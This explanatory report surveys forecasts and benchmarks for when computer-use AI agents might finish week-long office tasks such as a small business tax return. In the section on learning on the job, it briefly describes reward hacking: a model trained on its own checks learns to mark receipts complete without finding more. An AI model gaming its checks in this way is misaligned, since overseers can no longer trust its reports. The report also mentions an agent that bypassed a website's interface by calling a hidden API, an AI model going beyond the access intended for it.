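# When Will AI Agents Complete a Week of Office Work on a Computer?

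## What a week-long computer task is

A computer-use agent is an AI model, with its surrounding software, that carries out tasks on a computer through the screen, mouse and keyboard, and often through code. A person gives it an instruction in ordinary language, and the agent opens programs, reads the screen, clicks, types and saves files until it judges the task finished. It is still unclear how soon such an agent could complete a task that takes a skilled office worker a whole week.

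A small business's tax return is a useful test case. Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, described the job while offering an even bet on 2028 for its automation. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, and Dwarkesh Patel interviews AI researchers on the Dwarkesh Podcast.) The essay gives two versions of the task, which together come to seven parts:

1. Find the receipts, which lie scattered over email, Amazon orders, Slack chats and the websites of various suppliers.
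2. Work out which ones are missing.
3. Email the people who owe an invoice, and keep at it until the invoice comes.
4. Decide which purchases count as business expenses.
5. Ask the owner about the unclear cases.
6. Fill in the form.
7. Send it to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority.

Patel's standard of quality is what a competent general manager could do in a week. Very little of that work is arithmetic. *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) splits tax filing into collecting the documents, entering their contents into tax software, and calculating the return. Conventional software already does the calculation, so an agent with access to a tax program doesn't have to. Five of Patel's seven parts come before anyone starts on the form, and they consist of searching, following up and making judgments.

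### How the agent works

The model operates the computer only through a program on the user's side. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation for the company's Claude models, describes the cycle. The program sends the model the instruction and a list of available actions: take a screenshot, zoom in on a region, click at a point, type, press a key, scroll, wait. The model often requests a screenshot first, which the program takes and returns. The model then reasons about the image and requests an action, such as a left click 512 pixels from the left edge and 742 from the top. The program performs the click and reports back, and the model looks at the screen again. The loop ends when the model answers without requesting anything further, or when the program reaches a limit on the number of turns.

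An agent of this kind sees a series of still pictures and has no information beyond what the program has sent back. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes continues without checking that an action worked. The model can request several actions in one turn, such as a click, some typing and a new screenshot. The program should then run them in order and stop at the first failure, because text typed after a missed click could go into the wrong box.

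Besides clicking, an agent can operate a program by running commands, editing files directly, or using an application programming interface (API), which lets programs exchange data without a screen. Suppose the tax job needs twelve monthly invoices from one supplier's site. Using the screen, the agent opens the page, finds January's invoice, clicks the download button, checks that the file arrived, and repeats this for each remaining month. If the supplier offers an API, a few lines of code can fetch all twelve.

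In a middle approach, the model writes code that controls the mouse or the browser. OpenAI's developer guide recommends this for its GPT-6 Astra model because one call can combine many actions with loops and conditions. The agent still uses the same buttons as a person, but a single script replaces dozens of separate requests.

Which route is better depends on the site. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, compares reading a web page's underlying structure with looking at screenshots. Reading the structure is faster, but it can use many tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Screenshots use fewer. In the guide's examples, extracting the text is more efficient for a Wikipedia article, and screenshots are more efficient for finding a laptop case on Amazon. A tax job is likely to need both kinds of access, because a bank may offer a data export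 while a small supplier has only a login page and a download button.

### One invoice, and the terms for measuring it

A much smaller task can introduce the vocabulary. The owner tells the agent to get the March invoice from the web-hosting company's site, save it in the tax folder, and enter the date, supplier and amount in the expenses spreadsheet. This task has five requirements: the right invoice, the right folder and three correct cells.

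A *step* is one turn in which the agent observes the computer and acts. Clicking a search box, typing "March" and pressing Enter may take three steps, or one if the agent sends the three actions together. Step counts are therefore a poor way to compare agents that group their actions differently. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026), a set of long test tasks for computer-use agents, reports steps and individual actions separately.

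A *rollout* is one complete attempt at the errand, whether or not it succeeds. Model outputs vary, so a second rollout from the same starting point may go differently, and testers usually run several.

The *harness* is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and limits. In office work, it determines whether the model can run scripts or only click, whether it has any record of where it found the February invoice, and how many steps it can take. A test result reflects both the model and the harness, as Anthropic points out, and the same model in a different harness is in effect a different agent. For example, *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) adds command-line tools to the mouse and keyboard on the *OSWorld 2.0* tasks, while most of the official runs use only the screen.

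When the rollout ends, a tester scores it by checking the results, because the agent's closing message is poor evidence. In Anthropic's example, an agent says it has booked a flight, and the tester looks for the reservation in the database. For the invoice, the tester checks the folder and the spreadsheet.

Suppose the agent does the same errand for four suppliers. It meets all five requirements for the first, but for each of the other three it makes one mistake, entering the amount before sales tax. *Binary completion*, the share of tasks in which every requirement was met, is 25%. The *partial score*, the average share of requirements met, is 85% (17 of 20), even though three of the four amounts in the owner's spreadsheet are wrong.

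Pass-or-fail scoring gives the same zero to an agent that did nothing and to one that missed only the last check, so *OSWorld 2.0* scores each task against about 27 checkpoints on average. For tax returns, however, Bock and colleagues treat their strict measure, on which every line they check must match, as the only one that matters, because the IRS expects a correct return, not a nearly correct one.

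### Three meanings of "a week"

Forecasts about long tasks mostly measure a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it, regardless of how fast the AI agent works. By this convention, which the newsletter Understanding AI spells out, a week-long task takes a person 40 working hours. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, counts a month as 167 working hours.

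How long a task takes depends on who does it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, bases its times on skilled professionals who come to each task with little background, much as a new hire would. Patel's general manager presumably knows which credit card pays for the software and which supplier sends invoices only when asked. An equally able stranger could need much longer to prepare the same return, so a task that takes the manager a week may count as longer than a week by METR's measure.

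Adding up hours can also overstate how long a task is. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. Much of the tax job can be divided in the same way. If a business has 300 receipts and each takes six minutes to find and record, that is 30 hours of work, but each receipt could go to a different clerk. It is harder to divide the rest of the job, which consists of matching the receipts against the bank statements, spotting gaps and duplicates, and treating similar purchases alike. A 40-hour tax return may therefore contain much less than 40 hours of connected work, and two forecasters who agree about what agents can do could still disagree about how long this task is.

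"A week" can also mean seven calendar days, most of them spent waiting. The manager spends five minutes writing to a supplier on Monday, and the invoice arrives on Friday. For an agent, this delay is chiefly a problem of harness design. *The Agent Board* (Hunt, Nguyen and Gill, 2026) argues that most harnesses suit work that finishes in one sitting. When the agent has to wait, such a harness must either keep it running, paying for a model call each time it checks the inbox, or abandon the task. The paper proposes a shared task board instead. The agent posts a note about what it is waiting for and ends its turn, and the system wakes it when that arrives. Several products of 2026, including OpenAI's dots, Meta's Muse and SpaceXAI's Grok Bot, give the agent its own cloud computer, so it can keep working after the user closes the laptop. *The Agent Board* argues that keeping a machine on does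 not solve the problem of waiting.

Lastly, the agent's running time is the number of hours it spends working. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the software tasks they complete, partly because the agents take fewer actions. An agent may therefore need only a day for a week-long task, and a headline about an agent that ran for a week does not mean that it did a week-long task.

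The tax return can be long in one of these senses and short in another. The figures below are invented and assume an agent five times as fast as a person.

| State of the business's records | Skilled labour | From instruction to filing | Agent's running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy books, one supplier slow to reply | 3 hours | 9 days | 36 minutes |
| A year of unsorted receipts, all on file | 40 hours | 1 day | 8 hours |
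| Unsorted receipts and several slow suppliers | 40 hours | 3 weeks | 8 hours |

Only the second and third rows count as week-long tasks for the forecasts. An agent that completed the first would show that it can wait and then resume a task, a useful ability, but it would have done only a morning's work.

### Why end-to-end is stricter than the sum of the parts

To do the taxes end-to-end, the agent must get from the instruction to the finished result and consult the owner only on decisions that are the owner's to make. An agent could pass a separate test on each of Patel's seven parts and still fail at the whole job.

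Some of the gap comes from multiplying the success rates of the parts. If the agent gets each part right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all seven right in 0.95⁷ of its attempts, or about 70%. In real tasks the parts affect one another, which can raise or lower that figure. The agent may find a receipt it overlooked at the start when it checks the bank statement, and then the error does no harm. Other errors spread. Bock and colleagues note that a single entry, the taxpayer's filing status, feeds thousands of later calculations, and that one mistake often cascades through the lines below it.

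Separate tests also leave out the work of joining the parts together. The tax test by Bock and colleagues gives the model complete and correct inputs, which is reasonable when the aim is to measure calculation. In Patel's version, the agent has to notice that one of the twelve monthly phone bills is missing, though no file or instruction mentions it. A late invoice then changes a total the agent has already entered. *DeliverBench* (2026), a set of test projects drawn from professional work, includes this work of joining parts. The data and conclusions of one subtask constrain the later ones, a simulated client or reviewer sends comments that require changes to earlier work, and each project ends in a single package of files that must agree with one another.

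An expense claim in *OSWorld 2.0* is a smaller task of the same kind. The agent follows a written guide to an old reimbursement website, matches receipts in the email account to charges at the bank, and finds the employee's details in a previous report. While it works, a new email arrives that changes the claim. The records also contain an inconsistency that only the user can resolve, so the agent has to ask before it submits the claim.

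Knowing when to ask the owner a question is part of the job. The agent should ask whether a laptop was for the business or the family, but it should look for the receipt before asking where it is. An agent that sends forty questions a day gives most of the week's work back to the owner, and one that never asks will file guesses. METR raises the same ambiguity for much longer projects, asking whether an AI that can "do" a three-year project gets the feedback a manager would normally give a human or works entirely alone. METR's tasks involve no back-and-forth with a person, so they can't resolve this ambiguity.

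It is also sometimes unclear what a correct result would be. Anthropic advises testers to choose tasks on which two experts would independently give the same verdict. The sums on a tax return meet that test, but the choice of deductions sometimes does not, because two competent accountants can disagree about a home office or a business trip that includes a weekend. Patel's wording allows for this because it requires the work of a competent manager rather than a perfect return. Anyone who scores the task has to decide in advance which differences count as errors and which are choices a competent manager might have made.

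## Three views on the date

Some forecasters expect an agent to manage this kind of work by about 2027, Patel gave even odds on 2028, and others expect it in the 2030s or later. These dates are hard to compare because most of the forecasters were predicting different things. Patel's date is for an agent completing one tax return. Other dates are for company expense reports, a programming milestone, or every job a person can do from a laptop.

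### By about 2027

Patel took the tax example from his interview with two Anthropic researchers in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *How Does Claude 4 Think?*, released on 22 May 2025. Sholto Douglas worked on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by letting it attempt tasks and rewarding the attempts that succeed. Trenton Bricken studied what happens inside the models. In his essay eleven days later, Patel credited the pair with forecasting that by the end of 2026 a user could tell an AI to do their taxes and it would do them end-to-end.

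Douglas's forecast is more cautious in the transcript that Patel published. He was confident that by May 2026 an agent could book a flight or apply three effects in a row in Photoshop, but he doubted that anyone could trust it with a tax return by then. It would click through TurboTax, a popular tax program, but it might well miss something. Asked about taxes by the end of 2026, he said "Absolutely", but only for receipts and company expense reports. When Patel pressed him on the whole job, including the hotel bookings in the inbox and whether the champagne was a business expense, Douglas would commit only if someone at a lab cared enough to train a model on interpreting the tax code.

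Patel had complained that "if someone cares" was not a real prediction. Bricken disagreed because he thought the job was not very hard and mainly required someone to connect the agent to all the user's accounts and give it a memory system. Douglas guessed that one person-month would be enough. The condition affects what success would show, because a lab could pass Patel's test with either an agent trained specially for taxes or a general agent that had never practised them. An employer could infer much about the next week-long job only from the general agent's success.

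Both researchers thought that computer use lagged behind coding for temporary reasons. Patel had suggested a more pessimistic comparison: researchers trained a language model on two trillion tokens in 2007, long before such models were useful, and the clumsy computer-use demos of 2025 might be equally early. Douglas replied that he saw no fundamental difference between using a computer and writing software. He said that a screen can be turned into tokens like anything else, and that models could already locate objects in an image and reason about difficult concepts. He granted only that success on a computer task is slightly harder to check automatically than success in mathematics or coding.

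He also said the labs put their people on coding first because it was more valuable and easier to make progress on. Researchers, he added, liked to work on the kind of intelligence they respected in themselves. They were impressed by a model that beat them at a mathematics competition but not by one that built a better Excel model.

*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) describes a supply chain of companies building practice environments to teach models to navigate a browser or do financial modelling in Excel. Douglas had said this investment was missing, so if neglect was the main obstacle, it had ended by December 2025. Patel drew a pessimistic lesson from the investment, discussed below.

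Daniel Kokotajlo reached a similar date by another route. He left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research. In a comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast essay he told Patel that their timelines "aren't that different". He expected a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the work of the best programmers at an AI company, in early 2028, and thought this roughly matched the tax milestone. He allowed that the match might be loose, and that a superhuman coder might need to handle month-long tasks rather than week-long ones. At the growth rates he expected, the difference was less than a year. (Copies of the comment are unsigned. But the writer mentions working on *AI 2027* and later moving a median forecast from 2027 to 2028, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports the same move for Kokotajlo.)

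Tying taxes to coding means that the tax date moves whenever the coding date does, and the coding date has moved a lot. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median forward from late 2029 to mid 2028, so at some point after his comment to Patel it must have slipped by well over a year. By then the group had also redefined the milestone. An "Automated Coder" arrives when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave these dates for it, on the assumption that companies go as fast as they technically can:

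| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These three colleagues share a model and much of their evidence, but their medians differ by more than two years and their late dates by forty years.

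In November 2026 all of the forecasters moved their dates earlier. METR had spent three months inside Anthropic, estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this meant a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. All of the forecasters now think a "Superhuman AI Researcher" is likely in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. This is the point at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human team in the world working without AI. The forecasters' simpler extrapolations of current trends put it between July 2027 and the middle of 2028.

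In the same update, the group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Preparing a small business's tax return is white-collar work, so anyone who accepts this forecast should give at least the same odds that an agent will be able to do it by the end of 2027.

The argument is weakest in the step from AI research to other work. Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier explainer, but in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) he objects that they concern only the automation of AI research. People with long timelines mostly doubt the next step, because an AI that excels at AI research may still lack data from other fields, and METR's report contains no evidence on that. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who follows these forecasts closely, has a milder reservation. In *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), he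 puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

### About 2028

In his essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel gave three reasons, mostly about training, for betting that AI agents would not complete a week of office work by the end of 2026. He cautioned that he is not an AI researcher.

The first is the length of each attempt. An AI may have to do two hours of computer work before anyone can tell whether it did the job right, and processing images along the way takes more computing power, though Douglas had told Patel in the interview that the images were "not that bad". The second is data. Language models learned from an enormous amount of free text, and no comparable record exists of people using computers. Patel borrowed an illustration from Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. If GPT-4 were trained on only the text available in digital form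 in 1980, there would be far too little data, even with enough computing power.

His third reason is that even simple ideas take a long time to get working. The basic method behind the first "reasoning" models was to train them on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. Patel counted two years from the launch of GPT-4 to o1, OpenAI's first model of this type, though the preview version came after about eighteen months. He expected computer use to take longer because it involves an unfamiliar medium and less data.

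Patel also listed reasons he might be wrong. Training on text may already give a model a good sense of how menus and forms fit together. Reinforcement learning may need less data than he feared. Models that write good interface code could generate millions of toy programs to practise on. He had seen no public evidence that any of this would be enough, but the field had more researchers and more computing power than earlier efforts, and he thought the advantages and handicaps might roughly cancel out. He therefore used the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4 as a guide and arrived at 2028.

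Patel's even bet on 2028 leaves a 50% chance of a later date, which could be much later. He described his distributions as "super wide", and he expected the yearly chance of general AI to fall after 2030 because companies couldn't keep increasing their training compute more than fourfold a year. He also expected impressive demonstrations in 2026 and 2027, so these would not be evidence against his forecast. He bet that the agents behind them would still be unable to complete a long, involved project.

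He separately gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as a person does. His example was an AI video editor that, after six months, understands his preferences, channel and audience as well as a human editor would. Kokotajlo, who thought this was their only serious disagreement, gave even odds for such learning by the end of 2028. He expected AI to speed up AI research so much that an advance otherwise due in 2032 would come within a year of the coding milestone.

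Patel has since moved a long way towards that argument. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, Patel (2026) expects it by 2030 and thinks 2027 plausible. By superintelligence he means AIs at least as good as the best human experts in every field. He changed his mind in large part because of the speed of progress in mathematics, along with figures from the labs. Anthropic, for instance, reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

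Patel's opinion of current agents hasn't changed. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), published eleven days later, he says that AIs are still worse than people at almost everything. He points out that GPT-6 can solve a famous open problem in mathematics but can't work as his video editor. He expects AI to get very good at AI research first, and the resulting models to pick up everything else within about a year. His new view implies an earlier date than 2032 for learning on the job. It doesn't directly give a date for the tax return, which could come before the acceleration or as one of its results.

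### The 2030s or later

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the founders of Mechanize, gave much later dates in *AGI is still 30 years away*, a spring 2025 interview with Patel, who is an investor in the company. Asked when an AI could replace a remote worker, Erdil said around 2045. Besiroglu would take off "five years or by 20% or something", which comes to about 2040. Both were talking about an AI that can do everything a person can do remotely. That is a far broader target than a tax return, since it includes the hardest remote jobs.

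Besiroglu reasoned from the previous ten years, when the computing power behind the largest models grew by nine or ten orders of magnitude. AI gained a major new ability roughly every three years, or once per thousandfold increase. It learned to play complex games, then to handle language, then perhaps to reason abstractly and write code. An AI that could fully replace a remote worker might still need several more abilities, such as coherence over very long tasks, independent action, and a full grasp of images and video. But he thought the world could afford only another three or four orders of magnitude before AI took up a sizeable share of economic output, and at the old rate that would bring only one more ability.

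The date depends heavily on how many abilities one counts as missing, which is a matter of judgment. Someone who treats coherence and independent action as one problem gets a much earlier date from the same argument. Patel pushed for an earlier date. He said that turning a language model into a good chatbot had taken about 1% more compute and that reasoning had taken similarly little, and he asked why computer use would be different. Besiroglu answered that reasoning seems to need little compute only because of everything researchers had built beforehand, and that in 2015 it would have seemed insurmountable.

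The two sides also disagreed about what a job consists of. Erdil said the agents of early 2025 couldn't book a flight properly. He expected them to manage it by the end of the year but didn't think it would matter much, because even travel agents spend most of their time on other things. Patel objected that everything else people do on a computer is made up of tasks like booking a flight. Erdil replied that these tasks are connected, and that the difficulty is in putting them together.

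He gave an example of a model failing at a task it could probably explain. Asked how to get through Mount Moon, a cave in the video game *Pokémon Red*, Claude could probably give a decent answer. But when Claude played the game, it got stuck there for 48 hours. Similarly, an agent preparing taxes might be able to explain the rules on home offices but forget to apply them on the third day of the job.

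Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, has revised his date. His median for full automation is 2040, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a 27 November episode with Erdil and Kokotajlo. Erdil sees a 10–20% chance that, within the next three years, AI research will speed itself up enough to produce many years of progress in a few months. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%.

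Erdil's expectations for the near term have changed more than his median. In 2025 he said AI was still very far from playing an unfamiliar game from Steam, the online game shop. Besiroglu said finishing such a game would be a substantial reason to change his mind. Erdil now expects AIs that can beat any game on Steam in 2027. His 2040 date is for everything, so he could still be right even if an agent files Patel's taxes in 2028.

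Steelman Labs, a start-up, is pessimistic for a more technical reason. Its *Computer use is far from solved* (July 2026) calls the usual remedy of larger models and more tokens "a dead end". At the time, the best model completed 20.6% of the tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*, and the company says models succeed there largely by avoiding the interface. To book a hotel suite, one model read the website's source code to find its internal API, then sent the booking there directly. Steelman Labs argues that this takes far more reasoning than the click it replaces, and that some work can only be done through the interface. It also cites WebGames, a set of simple browser tasks on which people succeed more than 95% of the time and models do much worse.

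Steelman Labs has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it is developing the alternative it recommends, in which a large model makes the plan and a separate, fast component controls the mouse and keyboard. Its own chart suggests that the larger problem with the current approach may be expense rather than a dead end, since scores rise with the number of tokens, though each extra point takes sharply more tokens. The company gives no date for success, and its argument doesn't require a late one. If agents lack better mouse control, someone might supply it fairly quickly.

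### Does a week's work require learning on the job?

Patel's larger complaint about AI models is that they don't improve with practice, as an employee does. He spent perhaps a hundred hours trying to make them tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays for his podcast, and rated them five out of ten. He could adjust the instructions, but he couldn't give the kind of general feedback that turns a new editor into a good one.

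To explain the difference, Patel imagined teaching the saxophone in the following way. A student tries once, makes a mistake and has to leave. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without any practice. No student would learn to play this way, however good the notes were, but Patel thinks it is the only way users can teach a model. The model does pick up his preferences during a session, but it loses them when the session ends.

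Bricken had said on the podcast that even if AI progress stalled, companies could collect enough data on white-collar tasks to automate them within five years. Patel thought that less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear in that case, because models would do many of the subtasks but be unable to build up the context that makes someone useful. In his December essay, he asked why labs would pay to train models to use browsers and spreadsheets one skill at a time if they were close to an AI that learns like a person.

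Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, commented on the June Dwarkesh Podcast essay that reinforcement learning could work much more like human learning than Patel allowed. He guessed that people mostly learn at work by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. Sometimes a colleague tells them how it went, and sometimes they judge the result themselves. A model could train on both kinds of feedback.

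Greenblatt named two reasons why this works worse for models. The first is sample efficiency. A model learns less from each example than a person does, which hurts most when feedback is rare. The second is self-checking. A model that trains on its own verdicts will learn to exploit any flaw in them. If it gives itself credit whenever it marks the receipts as complete, it may learn to mark them complete sooner without finding any more receipts. Greenblatt considered both deficits a matter of degree, and both were shrinking.

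Like Patel, he put his median date for AI transforming the world at roughly 2032 and doubted that most white-collar work would be automated without further progress. But he thought some fine-tuning (extra training on examples of the task) and a little reinforcement learning would fix the podcast problems, and that nobody had yet built an easy-to-use product for this. He said the models of mid-2025 had a more basic problem with most other useful work, because they were poor agents or simply got confused. The newsletter Interconnects instead blamed tools that give a model too little of a person's recent work to go on, and expected memory features and links to other accounts to help.

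One tax return probably doesn't need this kind of learning, whether or not a permanent employee's job does. Patel's own dates imply this, since he put the tax job four years earlier. Most of what an agent must learn during the week can also be written down, unlike the feel of a saxophone. For example, if the owner says that the software subscription is for the business and the film subscription isn't, the agent can record both answers and apply them to the remaining months. It can also find examples in last year's return.

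The problem could still come up in two places. First, a week's work may not fit in a model's working memory, so the harness has to replace older material with a summary. Patel had seen Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, undo improvements that had taken effort to find because the summary left out the reasons for them. A tax agent could reverse the owner's decision about the laptop in the same way, which would be a failure of record-keeping. Second, Patel compares the agent with a manager who already knows the business. An agent new to the business might do the job well and still have to ask about things the manager knows, and it might ask the same questions again the following year.

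### Where the views part

Setting aside the broader targets, the forecasts for a week-long computer task differ on five points.

1. Whether operating the screen is still an obstacle. Douglas regarded seeing the screen as solved in 2025, while Steelman Labs still considers clicking and typing the bottleneck.
2. Whether agents can hold long work together. Patel thought a week's work might be made up of tasks like booking a flight. Erdil thinks that joining such tasks is a separate and harder ability.
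3. Whether sparse reward slows training. A long job may give the model only one signal, at the very end. Patel expected this to hold agents back, and Douglas thought computer use only slightly harder to check than code.
4. Whether the interval from GPT-2 to GPT-4 is a fair guide. Patel's 2028 depends on it. His comparison with 2007 would imply a much longer wait, and Douglas's person-month a much shorter one.
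5. Whether trends on software tasks carry over to office work. Kokotajlo's date for the tax job assumes that they roughly do. Tadepalli points out that faster AI research is not yet evidence of progress elsewhere.

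## Is operating the screen still an obstacle?

In a 2025 forecast, Patel wrote that one handicap for computer-use agents was having to rely on unfamiliar basic actions. For example, a language model has had little practice at dragging a file into a folder. If this is the main obstacle, agents won't complete a week of office work until they learn to use a mouse. By December 2026, the best models could click and type in ordinary office software almost without error. They still occasionally misread the screen, and they seldom notice when they do.

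### From 12% to 86% on short desktop tasks

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of 369 short tasks on a Linux desktop, was a standard test of this skill for two years. When the agent stops, a script checks the state of the machine, such as whether the right file exists with the right contents. Computer science students with basic computer skills also attempted the tasks, without having seen them or the programs before. They completed 72.4% of the tasks, and the median task took them 112 seconds.

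The best model in this first evaluation, from April 2024, completed 12.2% of the tasks. On the *OSWorld* website, the researchers attribute the low score mainly to trouble locating things on the screen and knowing how the software worked. Patel's description therefore fitted the agents of early 2024 well.

In July 2025 the team fixed tasks that users had reported as faulty and reissued the set as OSWorld-Verified. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of the official results, shows how fast the scores then rose for agents that used only the screen:

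| Date of result | Model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.9% |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% |
| March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% |
| April 2026 | Holo3, a small specialised model | 80.4% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% |

The company Intelligence Indeed reached 90.2% in July 2026 with an agent that could also run code. Most of these figures come from a single run, so a difference of a point or two between models means little.

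The newer models also make better use of extra steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 42.9% of the tasks with a limit of 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, went from 27.1% to 35.8% when the limit rose from 15 to 50 steps, but gained nothing from another 50, probably because it was already stuck.

Screen-only agents passed the students' score in April 2026. That score is a fairly low standard, because an accountant who uses the same program every day would presumably beat a student opening it for the first time. The students also worked on the original tasks, before they were repaired.

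With scores this high, the test can measure little further improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported results on *OSWorld 2.0* instead of OSWorld-Verified when the company released its new model in September. Tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* take an agent more than 250 steps on average, compared with fewer than 30 in the original.

### How accurate are the scores?

A script that checks the final state of a computer can score an attempt incorrectly. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 150 attempts that five tests, including OSWorld, had scored as failures. Two AI models reviewed every attempt, including the screenshots. Two groups of people then independently reviewed 104 of the attempts, including all those the models disagreed on.

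The reviewers concluded that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. In 16 cases the agent had done the task but the script rejected the result, sometimes because the script didn't allow for the agent's valid solution. In seven more, the task was impossible or something outside the agent's control blocked it. One OSWorld task, for example, concerns the battery percentage of a virtual machine that has no battery. The 15.3% is a rough estimate, since the four sets of reviewers put the rate between 7.7% and 20.2% on the attempts they all saw.

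For OSWorld alone, 10 of the 57 failure verdicts were wrong. If the same proportion held for Claude Fable 5, its true score would be about 88% instead of 86%. The correction may be larger for a strong agent, because impossible tasks make up more of its failures. *VeriCUA* (2026) reports a similar result for an AI system that checks agents' work. The system passed 28 OSWorld attempts that the official script had failed, and the script was wrong about roughly 18 of them.

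Dong and colleagues didn't audit any successes, where mistakes would make agents look better than they are. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert found such mistakes in 8 of 30 web attempts that earlier human reviewers had labelled successful. In one, the agent was asked to find an item pictured with a desktop screenshot but chose one with a phone screenshot.

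A score in the mid-80s could therefore be several points too low or too high, but errors of that size can't explain a rise from 12% to 86%.

### Clicking and dragging

Dong and colleagues also traced each of the 122 genuine failures to the earliest mistake that made the attempt fail. Only nine came from clicking in the wrong place or choosing the wrong control. The most common single mistake, which caused 36 failures, was repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results". Another 43 failures came from planning errors, such as breaking part of the instruction or repeatedly returning to a plan that wasn't working. The two AI reviewers agreed only moderately on these diagnoses, but bad clicks would still be a small share of the failures even if many of the labels were wrong.

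*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the actions directly. Each of its 305 tasks has about nine subgoals, which the agent must complete in order. The tasks need 3.5 programs on average, compared with 1.3 in OSWorld. An AI judge reviews the whole attempt and decides which steps made progress on a subgoal. The researchers tested the judge against 67,000 human labels.

Claude Opus 5 completed every feasible subgoal in 75.7% of the tasks, compared with a score of 83.4% on OSWorld. The older Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with 77.7%. These figures show how much an agent's score can drop when each part of a task depends on the one before, but they don't correct the OSWorld scores, because the tasks are different and harder. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 93% of the feasible subgoals, but it completed all of them in only 75% of the tasks. If its failures had been independent, it would have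 done so in roughly 50%. The failures are concentrated in fewer tasks because a failed subgoal tends to make later ones fail too.

For each kind of action, Wang and colleagues calculated how often a step made progress on a subgoal:

| Model | Clicks | Drags and pointer movements | Keyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86% | 41% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93% | 74% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89% | 74% | 93% |
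| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87% | 67% | 74% |
| MiniMax M3 | 39% | 24% | 78% |

These percentages probably understate how accurately the models control the mouse. An agent can click exactly where it intends and still open the wrong menu, so the click makes no progress. The judge also matched the human labels less closely on progress than on subgoal completion.

Even so, dragging is plainly harder than clicking for these models, which supports part of Patel's claim. But the figure for drags rose from 41% to 74% between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and Wang and colleagues suspect that Anthropic trained the newer model specifically to control the pointer. If a lab can teach a model an unfamiliar action between two releases, unfamiliar actions will probably delay agents by months, which does little to support a date in the 2030s.

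Models have also become better at locating things on the screen, their other main weakness in 2024. ScreenSpot-Pro tests whether a model can find a given item on the crowded, high-resolution screens of professional software. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra found 92.7% of the items, up from 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Some models still struggle in unusual environments. Claude Sonnet 5 completed 82% of the *OSWorld-Pro* tasks in less common programs, but only 61% of those in less common versions of Linux. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on both. *OS-Omni* (2026), a test covering phones and desktop computers, describes agents as efficient when the screen is simple and the goal is explicit, but still unreliable with dense layouts, shortcuts that differ between systems, and confirming that a file was saved. In the tax job, a supplier's badly designed billing site could combine several of these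 problems.

Steelman Labs' argument that clicking and typing are the bottleneck fits MiniMax M3 much better than it fits the leading models. MiniMax M3 often failed at actions as basic as clicking the button that closes a window. It completed only 28.9% of the *OSWorld-Pro* tasks, though it had scored 75.2% on OSWorld-Verified, above the students. A cheaper model, at least, can therefore score well on short tasks despite weak control of the mouse.

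### Office software from screenshots alone

The best evidence on the newest models comes from testing them on the programs that office workers use. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) describes a test that the benchmarking firm had planned to use to compare models. The top models scored so close to full marks that the firm published its findings instead.

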